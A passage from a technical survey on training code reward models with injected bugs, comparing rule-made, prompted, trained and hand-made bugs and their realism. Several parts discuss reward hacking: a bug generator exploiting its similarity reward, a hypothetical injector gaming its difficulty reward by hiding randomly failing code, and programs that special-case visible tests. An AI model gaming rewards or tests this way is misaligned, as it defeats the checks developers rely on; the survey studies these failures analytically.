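So far the filter has used whatever tests are available, but it matters which tests a mutant fails. For example, `moving_average` could have two hidden tests in addition to the earlier visible one, which uses `[1, 2, 3, 4]` with k = 2. In the first hidden test, `[5, 7]` with k = 2 should give `[6.0]`. In the second, `[1, 2, 3, 4]` with k = 0 should give an empty list.

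| Visible tests | Hidden tests | Evidence that the mutant is worse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | A defect that the visible tests already reveal | Mutant A (loop stops one window early) |
| Pass | Fail | A defect that only the hidden tests reveal | Mutant B (no check for k below 1) |
| Pass | Pass | None: the mutant is equivalent, or no test catches its bug | Mutant C (no check for k above the length) |
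| Fail | Pass | A defect that the hidden tests miss, or a faulty visible test | None of the three |

The mutant that changes `k < 1` to `k <= 1` also passes all three tests because none of them uses k = 1. It belongs in the same row as mutant C, although it has a real bug.

During reinforcement learning, a program like mutant A already earns 0 from the tests, so a low score from a reward model adds no information. Mutant B passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, so it earns 1, the same as the original program, and the update reinforces both equally. A reward model can add information here if it has learned to score mutant B lower. The same applies to programs that special-case the visible tests, since they also fail the hidden ones.

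A developer who filters only on the visible tests keeps mutant A and discards mutant B. If the reward model is meant to correct the tests, this filter removes the pairs that would have helped it do so.

This can affect a lot of data. At Meta, 29% of the mutants the language model wrote both compiled and passed the existing tests. The system's own detector classified about half of these, 4,660 mutants, as changing the program's behaviour. These are candidates for mutant B's row, but they still lack a failing input.

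### Finding a failing input

The most direct remedy is a larger test suite. Foster and colleagues had a language model write tests aimed at particular surviving mutants, and kept a test only if the original program passed it and the mutant failed. The 4,660 candidate mutants yielded 571 tests, but most of the mutants still had no test that distinguished them from the original. Of the 571 tests, 277 executed no new lines of code, so a developer who added tests only to raise coverage would have discarded almost half of them.

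Yu and colleagues also had a language model write wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then write tests to catch them. If a patch that behaves like the reference fails a test, the test is probably too strict, and their system loosens it. The method therefore addresses both tests that accept wrong patches and tests that reject correct ones. However, three language models decide by majority vote which patches are equivalent to the reference, so a wrong vote can still produce a bad test.

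In differential testing, the developer runs the original and the mutant on many generated inputs and looks for one where they differ. The original supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them. Bottman and Oblomkov check their models' counterexamples this way, accepting an input if the reference runs on it without an error and the other program returns something different, crashes or runs out of time.

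A difference in behaviour isn't always a defect, though. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* compared model-written patches with the developers' own fixes and examined a sample of those that behaved differently. Only 28.6% were incorrect. The share should be higher for mutants, since they come from one arbitrary edit rather than another programmer's reading of the task. But even mutant C would fail Bottman and Oblomkov's check at k = 4.5, where the original returns an empty list and the mutant crashes. The developer therefore has to decide which inputs are allowed before generating any, in this case lists of numbers and whole-number values of k.

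Differential testing also treats the original as correct. If the original has a bug, a mutant that repairs it will behave differently from the original and can end up as the rejected program. Running more inputs makes this mistake more likely because it detects more of the repairs. Independent tests of the original therefore have to come first.

The failing input is worth storing with the pair, whichever method finds it. In Bottman and Oblomkov's fine-tuning data, each buggy program comes with a counterexample from a test it failed. For mutant B, the record would be the call `moving_average([1, 2, 3, 4], 0)`, the expected empty list, and the division by zero that occurs instead. Anyone who doubts the label can run that call or argue that the task doesn't allow k = 0. If an audit later finds a faulty test, as happened repeatedly in Zhang's study, the developer can remove only the pairs that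 depend on it.

Mutants with no known failing input are best left out of a preference dataset. *Cerebro* treated every mutant that survived its tests as equivalent, which is workable for comparing ways to select mutants, but in a preference dataset it would label the `k <= 1` bug as good code.

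## Producing bugs by rule, by language model, by trained generator and by hand

A wrong program with a known failing input can serve as the rejected half of a preference pair, however it was produced. Developers get such programs in four main ways: they apply fixed rules, prompt a language model to insert a bug, train a model to insert bugs, or pay people to insert them by hand.

| Source of bugs | Cost | Variety | Subtlety | Control over the kind of error |
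|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Little beyond running the tests | Only the edits on the list | Depends on the rule, from a shifted bound to an endless loop | Exact |
| Prompted language model | Thousands of tokens per bug | Potentially wide, but repetitive without guidance | Mixed, with some bugs that give themselves away | Partial, through the prompt |
| Trained generator | A training run, then about the same as prompting | Can shrink to whatever earns the most reward | Depends on how the reward measures it | Indirect, through the training data or reward |
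| People | Months of paid work | Wide | High when people test their bugs against a detector | High, with a written explanation of each bug |

These ratings come from separate experiments on different tasks. None of the studies below trains code reward models on equal numbers of pairs from each source, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

### Fixed rules

A rule-based tool doesn't need a language model, so most of the computing time goes into running the tests. Bottman and Oblomkov made their MBPP bugs this way, although 248 of the 974 tasks yielded none.

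Rules also let the developer set the exact mix of errors, but each rule works only on code that contains something for it to change. *SWE-smith* (2025) creates training tasks for repair agents by breaking real Python projects. Some of its rules edit classes, so they produce no bugs in a project that defines no classes.

Rule-made bugs can be hard to spot. Before fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter coding model correctly classified 62% of Bottman and Oblomkov's held-out buggy programs and 71% of the correct ones, where guessing would average 50%. Fine-tuning raised the figures to 66% and 80%, but the model still missed about a third of the single-edit bugs.

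Rules can also follow the structure of one kind of task. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) applies them to optimisation modelling, where a language model turns a written problem into code for a solver. The code defines variables, constraints, and an objective to maximise or minimise. Code with a mistake in one of these parts often still runs and returns a plausible number. When a language model reviewed its own work over three rounds, it corrected 66.7% of the errors that stopped the code from running or made the problem infeasible, but only 21.4% of the errors that still let the code return an answer.

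Zhou and colleagues wrote ten mutation operators for this second kind of error. Two change variables by relaxing a type or removing a bound. Three change the objective by reversing its direction, flipping the sign of a coefficient or dropping a term. The other five change constraints by flipping a comparison, shifting a constant, swapping two variables, mismatching loop indices or deleting the constraint.

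For example, a bakery makes x loaves and y cakes, both whole numbers. Each loaf earns 3 and takes one oven hour, and each cake earns 5 and takes two. The bakery has 40 oven hours and can sell at most 30 cakes. The correct program maximises 3x + 5y subject to x + 2y ≤ 40 and y ≤ 30. It returns 120, from 40 loaves and no cakes.

| Operator | Edit | Solver's answer | Is the mutant worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
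| Reverse the direction | maximise becomes minimise | 0 | Yes |
| Flip a comparison | x + 2y ≤ 40 becomes x + 2y ≥ 40 | none, since profit has no limit | Yes, but the solver already exposes it |
| Relax a type | x and y may be fractions | 120 | Yes, since the bakery can't sell part of a loaf |
| Delete a constraint | remove y ≤ 30 | 120 | No, since the oven hours already limit y to 20 |

The team kept every mutant that ran and returned an objective value, and does not describe checking whether that value was wrong. In the bakery example, this filter discards the mutant with the flipped comparison and keeps the other three, including the one with the deleted constraint, which is an equivalent mutant.

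For the sampled failures in the same dataset, Zhou and colleagues did compare the answer with the known optimum. Doing the same for mutants would remove the one with the deleted constraint, but it would also remove the one with the relaxed type, which has a real modelling error that these particular numbers hide. Matching answers also hid errors when they tested the finished system on 100 problems with reference formulations. The answer matched on 49, but only 47 of the formulations were right. In one case the task was to invest exactly 200,000 yuan, and the system wrote "at most 200,000". The best plan used the whole sum anyway, so the answers agreed.

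The reward model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 8,254 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Zhou and colleagues tested it on programs that a language model had written in a single attempt. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | Same model before training | GPT-4.1 Nano | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
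| NL4Opt | 0.546 | 0.596 | 0.744 |
| ComplexLP | 0.619 | 0.701 | 0.820 |
| ComplexOR | 0.576 | 0.611 | 0.833 |

These are large gains on naturally occurring errors, but they don't show that the mutants helped. The training data mixed mutants with sampled failures, which are the same kind of program as those in the test set. The paper reports no version trained without mutants, in either the main experiments or the appendices, and doesn't report how many of the 8,254 pairs contain a mutant.

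In at least one case, the reward model compared the code with the task. A ComplexLP problem required whole-number quantities of food, and a program that enforced this scored 0.72. When the team changed only the problem description to allow fractions, the same program's score fell to 0.41. A model that only looked for signs of editing would have given the same score both times.

The scores were less useful for picking among finished programs. On three harder benchmarks, single attempts had accuracies of 47.6%, 41.4% and 44.4%. Reranking complete candidates raised the first two to 52.4% and 50.5% and left the third unchanged. A search that used the scores while building each program in stages reached 64.3%, 82.9% and 66.7%. Replacing the reward model with a general language model in that search lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on each benchmark.

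### Prompting a language model

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) prints a typical prompt for bug injection. The model receives a programming problem and a correct Python solution, with instructions to introduce one or a few subtle bugs. The result must still be valid Python and fail at least one unit test. The model may not rewrite the code drastically or change the function signature, the imports or the input and output format. It must return only the complete buggy program.

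Most of these conditions exclude bugs that parsing the code or running it once would reveal. The ban on drastic rewriting also helps make the result a hard negative.

Developers can steer the kind of error a language model produces by naming it in the prompt. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system for producing software engineering tasks, varies its requests using a list of bug types, such as an off-by-one error or altered operator precedence. The prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) names a category, such as assignment, checking or algorithm, and allows the model to modify only one line. This still leaves the bug's location and effect up to the model, so the developer has less control than with a rule, which fixes the edit itself.

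Models without special training sometimes mark the bug they insert, which spoils the result. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports generated Java code with the literal tag `<bug>` in the middle of an expression, and comments such as "Here is the bug". *SWE-Hub*'s prompt forbids comments that reveal the bug. Stripping comments automatically is safer than relying on the prompt, and a parser will reject a stray tag.

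Asking a model for a program that fails a unit test doesn't guarantee that the program will fail it, so the developer still has to run the tests. In *SWE-smith*, a model asked to insert bugs into working functions produced 17,887 usable bugs from 31,950 candidates (56%). *SWE-smith* also had a model rewrite functions as well as it could and kept the versions that turned out to be wrong, which yielded 4,173 usable bugs from 11,908 candidates (35%).

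*SWE-Hub* uses both methods too. To rewrite a function, it removes the body and has the model write a new one from the surrounding file. The new version often misses edge cases such as an empty list. The model makes these mistakes while trying to write correct code, so they are much like sampled failures.

Inserting a bug also takes fewer tokens than rewriting code. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), which builds repair tasks from past bug fixes in real projects, reports 4,460 to 10,230 tokens for each inserted bug and 34,920 to 62,820 for each rewrite. Its own method took 17,450 tokens, and letting an agent break code by accident while adding a feature, as in the BugPilot system, took 2.29 million. At the reported rates for insertion, 50,000 bugs would take 223 million to 512 million tokens, though short standalone programs should need far fewer.

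For that price, a language model can produce errors outside any list of small edits. This version of `moving_average` keeps a running total instead of adding up each window afresh:

```python
def moving_average(xs, k):
    if k < 1 or k > len(xs):
        return []
    total = sum(xs[:k])
    out = [total / k]
    for i in range(k, len(xs)):
        total += xs[i] - xs[i - k + 1]
        out.append(total / k)
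    return out
```

When the window moves, the code should subtract `xs[i - k]`, the number that drops out, but it subtracts the next one. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and k = 2 it returns `[1.5, 2.0, 2.5]` instead of `[1.5, 2.5, 3.5]`. No single edit to the original function produces this program.

Pairing the new version with the original, though, brings back the weakness of sampled pairs, because a reward model could learn to penalize running totals in general. The developer can avoid this by repairing the new version and using the repaired copy as the chosen program. The pair then differs only in the `+ 1`, and the dataset gains an algorithm that the original collection lacked.

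Some code reward models are already trained on bugs that a language model was prompted to write. Paul and colleagues took instruction-tuning data (requests paired with good answers) and had a model introduce algorithmic or syntactic bugs into the answers, which gave 54,969 pairs for the *Themis* training mixture. The syntactic bugs are probably less useful for training, since a parser can already find them. The algorithmic bugs are useful only if the model actually broke the program, which is hard to confirm when an instruction comes without tests.

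### Bugs in whole repositories

Larger programs leave more room for errors that span several files. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model alternate between injecting bugs into real repositories and repairing them. They did this to train repair agents, not reward models, but their work on injection is relevant here because they compared three ways of prompting for bugs.

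Simply asking the model to introduce a bug worked worst. It tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable produced better training tasks. Mixing these removals with reverted changes from the project's history, which can bring back bugs that developers had fixed, worked best.

This ranking may not hold for reward models. A repair agent is given the tests that its fix must pass and has to write the missing code, so a large deletion requires a lot of work. A reward model only has to detect that something is wrong, and a large gap is easy to detect. The change from 0 to 1 is easy to repair once a failing test points to it, but a reward model has no such test and may well miss it.

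Wei and colleagues' validation would suit either purpose. The injecting agent submits the change that creates the bug, a script that runs the tests, a program that reads the results, a list of the test files, and a second change that weakens the tests to hide the bug. The system then checks that enough tests pass on the original code, that the bug makes some of them fail, and that weakening the tests removes some of those failures.

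The system also checks that every edited file contributes to the bug. It restores one file at a time to its correct version, leaves the others broken and reruns the tests. If no failing test starts to pass, the edit to that file had no effect that the tests could detect, and the system rejects the whole submission. Applying this check to individual edits would strip a rejected program of harmless changes, which a reward model might otherwise learn to penalise.

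The weakened tests could also be useful in preference data. If a developer uses them as the visible tests and keeps the original tests hidden, a bug that passes the weakened suite is like mutant B, which only the hidden tests reveal. Wei and colleagues require only some of the failing tests to pass after weakening, so the developer would have to select the bugs that pass the whole weakened suite.

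### Training a generator

If prompted bugs are too obvious, a developer can train a model to write better ones, most directly by showing it real errors. *Diff-Based Code Corruption* collected accepted and rejected submissions written by people and kept pairs that were at least 70% similar. It fine-tuned a language model to take the correct program and produce the diff, a list of changed lines, that turns it into the buggy one. Models did better at this than at writing out the full buggy program. The similarity threshold excludes submissions that take an entirely different approach, so the generator learns mostly local mistakes.

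Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of human errors, but the developer has to define a reward for good bugs. A student course project from 2025 tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, on MBPP tasks with short solutions. The students first fine-tuned the generator on bugs made with 13 fixed rules, then rewarded it for bugs that failed the tests, stayed close to the original text, and fooled a discriminator, a second small model that learned to tell correct solutions from buggy ones.

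For a program that fails the tests, the reward is

R = −ln[(1 − D)(1 − s) + ε]

where D is the discriminator's probability that the program is correct, s is the similarity to the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A program that passes the tests gets D + s − 3, which is never more than −1.

Without ε, the first formula splits into −ln(1 − D) − ln(1 − s). Raising D from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising the similarity s from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.30. It is therefore easier to get a high reward by changing a single character than by writing a convincing error.

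The generator's output fits this account. On the training tasks, its failing programs had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the rule-made ones. The students sorted 385 outputs by hand, allowing more than one category per output. The generator had commented something out in 154 of them, renamed a variable in 103 and changed a constant in 62. Another 44 were unchanged copies of the original.

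One of the "subtle" bugs they show is an extra closing parenthesis. A person can easily overlook it, but Python raises a syntax error instead of running the file. Textual similarity to the correct code is a poor measure of how hard a bug is to detect, at least for a reward model meant to find bugs that tests and parsers miss.

The generator collapsed after about four hours of training and began to repeat the function header followed by meaningless Russian characters. The discriminator, which had been trained only on code, gave this output a high score. The students used a version of the generator saved before the collapse.

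To test whether the generated bugs were useful, they trained another half-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the code-writing model more likely to write the chosen program and less likely to write the rejected one, without using a separate reward model. The table gives pass@1, the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt.

| Training | Test set | Validation set |
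|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions only | 0.353 | 0.316 |
| DPO with rule-made bugs | 0.415 | 0.395 |
| DPO with generated bugs | 0.420 | 0.500 |

The two kinds of bug give nearly the same result on the test set, where 0.415 and 0.420 differ by two problems out of 405. The validation gap looks larger, but it amounts to only four problems out of 38, and the students had also used that set to choose their training settings. The untrained model also scored 0.500 on the validation set, so the generated bugs brought no improvement there.

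The rule-made bugs were also a weak baseline. The students picked one of the 13 rules at random for each program and tried again if the result didn't fail the tests, so rules that break almost any program produced a disproportionate share of the bugs. Of the 385 rule-made bugs, 193 made the program return `None` at once, wait for keyboard input, loop forever or sleep until the time limit. Only nine changed an arithmetic operator, a comparison or a loop bound.

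These crude bugs produced almost the whole gain on the test set, which suggests that subtlety made little difference here. A policy might improve simply by learning to avoid code that never finishes. The experiment provides little evidence about code reward models in any case, because the students never measured how well a trained model scores programs it hasn't seen.

Wei and colleagues trained their bug injector with a reward based on difficulty instead of similarity. If s is now the share of repair attempts that succeed, the injector's reward for a valid bug is 1 − 1.8s when some attempts succeed and others fail, and −0.8 when all succeed or all fail. Its reward for an invalid bug is −1. With eight attempts per bug, the average reward is highest for bugs that the solver fixes about once in every four or five attempts.

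A reward that checked only whether the bug was valid worked almost as well as one that also rewarded difficulty. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single success rate gives the injector too little information about what made a bug hard. They also note that the injector could in theory cheat by adding code that fails at random and obscuring the whole codebase so that nobody can find that code. The success rate would then stay at the ideal level while the solver learned nothing.

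### Paying people to insert bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known use of hand-made bugs. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reads a question and a program and writes a critique of the code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and explained each one as though they had caught it in a code review.

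The contractors also had to test their bugs on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. The team replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project, so the contractors then needed bugs that the newer critic would miss. A developer of code reward models could similarly show contractors the current model's scores and ask for bugs that it overlooks.

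Data collection took several months. Contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique, though the paper does not report how long inserting a bug took. At that pace, hand-made bugs are probably more practical for testing a reward model than for supplying most of its training pairs.

CriticGPT's training depended on the written explanations. Contractors compared several critiques of the same program, and a reward model learned to predict their ratings. This reward model scores critiques rather than code. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when the program had no known bug, and agreed more often when they could check whether a critique had found a known one.

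Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 62.8% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, which earlier contractors had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs were easier for people to find, which made the human critiques stronger, so the smaller lead doesn't mean that the critic simply failed to generalise.

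However, before the team added a search step that produces longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The contractors' choice of bugs therefore affected which errors CriticGPT reported. Similarly, if a reward model's rejected programs all come from one list of rules, the choice of rules could affect which bugs the model detects.

Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. This is the only result in these studies that isolates how much inserted bugs help critics catch natural ones, although GPT-4 did the grading. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critics did worse because contractors disagreed about critiques of unmodified code, which made the reward model worse. If so, the result is weaker evidence about code reward models, because tests can label a pair of programs without anyone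 judging a critique.

In a side experiment closer to code reward modeling, the researchers trained classifiers on good and bad code to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small classifiers did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, so the inserted bugs had no obvious sign that gave them away. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model that only outputs a score can therefore miss bugs that a related model finds when it writes out its objections.

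In another test, critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to a hard competition problem. The contractors saw one solution that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running any code. The failing solutions were a model's own attempts rather than programs that someone had damaged, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in them.

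## Injected bugs compared with the mistakes found in real code

A reward model trained on injected bugs will usually do well on further injected bugs, because they come from the same rules or prompts as its training data. It may have learned to judge whether a program works, or it may have learned to recognize code that has been altered to add a bug. The second skill doesn't help it judge a policy's own programs, because their bugs weren't added that way.

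### Marks of injection

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a training set might contain mostly shifted loop bounds, while the policy's programs fail because they use a slow algorithm or solve the wrong problem. The mismatch is worse with shortcut learning, where the model relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't the reason one program is better.

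The mutants of `moving_average` have several such features. Mutant A turns `+ 1` into `+ 0`, which programmers rarely write. Mutant B is missing half of its guard. If the original had a comment above the guard, such as "no windows if k is below 1 or above the length", mutant B would keep the comment even though the code no longer makes both checks.

In a project that people maintain, a comment that doesn't match the code is a fair reason to suspect a bug. This check helps less with a policy's mistakes, because a policy that misreads the task will probably repeat the misreading in both the code and the comment, so the two will match.

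Some simple algebra shows why injected pairs can't separate the two explanations. Suppose the reward model's score gap on a pair is

Δ = a·K + b·M

K is 1 when the chosen program is correct and the rejected one isn't. M is 1 when only the rejected program has marks of editing, −1 when only the chosen program has them, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b measure how much the model relies on correctness and on marks of editing, respectively.

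In a pair made by injection, K and M are both 1, so the gap is a + b and the loss depends only on that sum. A model with a = 3 and b = 0 has the same loss, 0.049, as one with a = 0 and b = 3. When both programs come straight from a policy, M is 0. The gap is still 3 for the first model, which learned correctness, but 0 for the second, which learned marks.

Learned bug detectors are also sensitive to where a bug is. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much attention a code model gives each statement, meaning the weight of the statement's tokens in the model's internal representation. They used a language model to insert bugs only in the statements with the least attention. Trained detectors had a false negative rate up to 40.53% higher on these bugs than on bugs from two other mutation tools.

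In one bug that a detector missed, a Java method sets the object it should build to null and then returns null. A programmer would probably notice that at once, so a bug that is hard for a model to detect isn't necessarily subtle. The bug-injection method takes about nine seconds per mutated program and needs no training. A developer could use it to create rejected programs with the kinds of bugs that their own reward model misses.

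### Detectors trained on injected bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) measured how much of a detector's success on injected bugs carries over to real ones. The main detector reads one Python function and classifies it as buggy or correct. It was built on CuBERT, a code model with 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

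One kind of bug in the study was variable misuse, where the code uses one variable in place of another. In a real example from the image library imgaug, a condition tests `x_px` three times and `y_px` once, when it should test each twice. People make this mistake when they copy an expression and forget to change a name. The injected bugs were instead chosen uniformly at random from all possible swaps, many of which a programmer would never make.

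After training on equal numbers of correct functions and injected bugs, the detector was nearly perfect on a test set of 336 correct functions and 336 injected bugs. He and colleagues then replaced the injected bugs with 336 real ones from GitHub. Precision, the share of flagged functions that are buggy, fell by 7%, and recall, the share of buggy functions that it flags, fell by 56%. When they raised the number of correct functions to 61,539, to imitate the mix in real projects, precision was only 3%. Performance fell similarly for a different type of network, even when its training bugs came from BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to inject.

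Precision fell to 3% mostly because the large set has 183 correct functions for every buggy one. A later version of the detector, also trained only on injected bugs, had a recall of 35.4% and a precision of 3.43% on this set. It flagged 119 of the 336 buggy functions and about 3,350 (5.4%) of the correct ones. If the set had only 336 correct functions, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give about 18 false alarms and a precision of 87%.

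To recover some of the loss, He and colleagues trained in two phases. For variable misuse, they trained the model first on about 147,000 injected bugs and as many correct functions, then on 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same data, all tested on real bugs in the realistic mix.

| Training data | Variable misuse: precision / recall | Wrong operator: precision / recall |
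|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4% / 35.4% | 9.7% / 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% / 0% | 47.7% / 25.9% |
| Both in a single phase | 5.7% / 24.1% | 13.0% / 41.6% |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs in a realistic mix | 35.6% / 6.3% | 26.9% / 5.9% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs in a realistic mix | 64.8% / 13.7% | 52.3% / 44.0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second phase used real bugs. Using them roughly doubled precision for both kinds of error and raised recall on wrong operators from 5.9% to 44.0%. This is good evidence that the injected bugs were part of the problem, in addition to the unrealistic mix. The result for a third kind of bug, swapped function arguments, supports this less clearly. Using real bugs raised precision from 44.2% to 73.7%, but the detector found 14 of the 246 bugs instead of 19.

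Injected bugs were still useful for the first stage of training. The model trained only on real cases of variable misuse learned to classify every function as correct. Training on everything at once didn't work well either, because the injected bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to 1. Mixing a few hundred sampled failures into a large set of mutants may therefore help little, and it might be better to save them for the end of training.

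He and colleagues also found that the model sometimes had difficulty distinguishing a correct function from its buggy copy, a known risk with hard negatives. They added a loss term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two functions apart. Without this term, precision fell from 64.8% to 60.0% on variable misuse and from 52.3% to 48.0% on wrong operators, with little change in recall.

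The "real bugs" extracted from GitHub included many code-quality corrections mislabelled as bug fixes, so the detector learned to flag code-quality issues. The team ran the finished detector on the latest versions of 1,118 projects and inspected 100 of its warnings about operators. Only 6 were bugs. Another 80 concerned code quality, mostly Python conventions such as writing `is None` instead of `== None`.

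### What carries over to ranking two programs

The collapse in precision matters less for a reward model, because the model compares programs with each other. If it ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one 90% of the time, that rate does not depend on how common correct programs are.

The mix of correct and wrong programs matters again when the reward model picks one program from many, but this time the correct programs may be the rare ones. If a policy solves a hard task in one of 64 attempts, the correct program has to outscore 63 wrong ones. If the reward model ranks 90% of such pairs correctly, about six wrong programs will outscore the correct one on average.

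The loss of recall is more worrying, but it doesn't necessarily mean the detector would rank pairs wrongly. He and colleagues judged each function against a fixed threshold and didn't compare a bug with its own fix. The detector could have called both versions correct while scoring the buggy one slightly worse, which would count as a success in a preference pair. But average precision, which measures ranking without a fixed threshold, was three to four times higher after two-phase training than after training on injected bugs alone, except on swapped arguments. The detector trained only on injected bugs was therefore worse at ranking too, at least across unrelated functions.

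Today's reward models have an advantage over that detector because they are usually larger, have seen far more code, and are given the task as well as the program. CuBERT was given only the function, with no description of what the code was supposed to do. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a much larger model, got better at finding natural bugs when its training included inserted ones, so a severe drop in performance on real bugs isn't inevitable.

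A reward model also has a different target, since it has to catch the policy's mistakes, which may resemble injected bugs more or less than human mistakes do. The 56% figure is therefore a poor forecast for current models. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on held-out injected bugs and still fail on more than half of real ones, so a developer should also test the reward model on failures sampled from the policy.

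### Bugs that nobody meant to insert

Another way to get realistic bugs is to let a model make its own mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a real Python project and told it to add a new feature without breaking anything that already worked. Whenever an existing test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. They also told the same agent to insert subtle bugs on purpose, then compared the two sets with each other, with the bugs in *SWE-smith*, and with the real ones in SWE-bench Verified.

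| | Accidental bugs | Deliberate bugs | *SWE-smith* | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in tokens | 4,376 | 435 | 598 | 394 |
| Average number of files changed | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share that Claude Sonnet 4 repaired | 41.4% | 54.6% | 65.9% | 70.8% |

The team used a language model to help sort the bugs by type. The accidental bugs had a similar mix of types to human-made bugs, while most deliberate bugs involved inconsistent stored data or objects that two parts of a program shared by mistake. Part of that difference comes from the prompt, which told the agent to focus on runtime state and shared references.

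The accidental bugs are the least realistic in the table by size, at 11 times the length of the real ones. They were also not the hardest to repair for every model, since GPT-4o repaired 18.5% of them and only 13.4% of the deliberate ones.

Sonwane and colleagues used the bugs to train repair agents. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5,621 successful repairs of older bugs solved 49.87% of SWE-bench Verified. They then trained it on about 1,200 more repairs, all of one kind of bug. Its score stayed at 49.87% with deliberate bugs, rose to 50.53% with *SWE-smith* bugs, and rose to 51.93% with accidental bugs. Accidental bugs therefore led to about ten more solved tasks, out of 500, than deliberate bugs. The same training on accidental bugs slightly lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score, from 41.13% to 40.40%. These results only weakly favour accidental bugs, and they concern agents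 that fix code rather than reward models that score it.

Accidental bugs would also make poor preference pairs if each buggy program were paired with the original. The rejected program would contain an entire new feature, averaging 416 more lines than the original, so a reward model could lower its loss by preferring shorter code. A developer could instead have the agent keep working until the tests pass, then pair the working version of the feature with the broken one. Both programs would then contain the feature, and the chosen program would be the edited version.

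### Edits that leave the behaviour alone

A matched control is an edit that changes the text of similar code but not its behavior. It tests whether a model responds to defects or to any edit. A model that scores correctness should lower its score for the defect and leave it unchanged for the control.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four general language models, all older than today's leading ones. Each model was given a programming problem and a program, and estimated the probability that the contest would accept the program. The team hadn't trained any of the models on injected bugs, so the test measures how well such models detect small defects rather than whether bug injection teaches shortcuts.

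The test began with 134 accepted programs in C, C++ and Java. Four mutation operators introduced defects, each confined to one place. The operators narrowed a 64-bit integer to 32 bits, shifted a boundary comparison, dropped a loop's last iteration, or changed a plus to a minus. Together they produced 348 defective programs.

Two neutral operators produced another 207 programs. One changed `i++` to `++i` in a loop header, where the two are interchangeable, and the other inserted a comment. The main analysis used only cases where the judge had given the original program a probability of at least 0.5, and it counted a drop of more than 0.05 as a reaction.

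| Judge | Real submissions (AUC) | Defects against neutral edits (AUC) | Reactions to defects | Reactions to neutral edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.754 | 0.866 | 113 of 144 | 11 of 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.902 | 0.848 | 225 of 296 | 27 of 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 | 0.751 | 161 of 287 | 14 of 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.622 | 0.838 | 137 of 200 | 1 of 129 |

All four judges responded mainly to the defects, which lowered the estimated probability by 0.49 to 0.69 on average, while neutral edits lowered it by 0.004 to 0.092. The subtlest defect, the narrowed integer, lowered Gemini's estimate by only 0.22 and the others' by 0.40 to 0.45.

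DeepSeek reacted to 15% of the neutral edits, and the change to `++i` alone lowered its estimate by 0.124 on average. Some of these reactions may be noise, because the judges' estimates also changed when contestants resubmitted identical code.

The reactions to defects are probably underestimated, because some of the programs counted as defective may still be correct. Amin and colleagues never ran them to confirm that they fail, since the contest's hidden tests run only inside its own system. In 35 of the programs, the edit is in a guard condition and may not change what the program does.

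Claude separated injected defects from neutral edits well, with an AUC of 0.838, and hardly ever reacted to a harmless change. But with the same kind of input, its AUC on the contestants' real submissions was 0.622, not far above chance. DeepSeek did better on real submissions than on injected defects. A score on injected bugs is therefore a poor substitute for a test on real submissions.

Differences in the kinds of error may explain part of the gap. Of the 359 submissions the contest rejected, 147 exceeded the time limit, usually because of a slow algorithm. None of the four operators turns a fast algorithm into a slow one. The two columns also measure different things. The injection test compares each program with its own original, which cancels out the difficulty of the problem, while the test on real submissions pools attempts at 13 problems.

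Neither neutral edit looks much like a defect, though. A model that distrusts added zeros or missing checks would pass this control, because `++i` and a new comment have neither. A stricter control copies the appearance of the defect, as in these edits to `moving_average`, assuming that k is a whole number:

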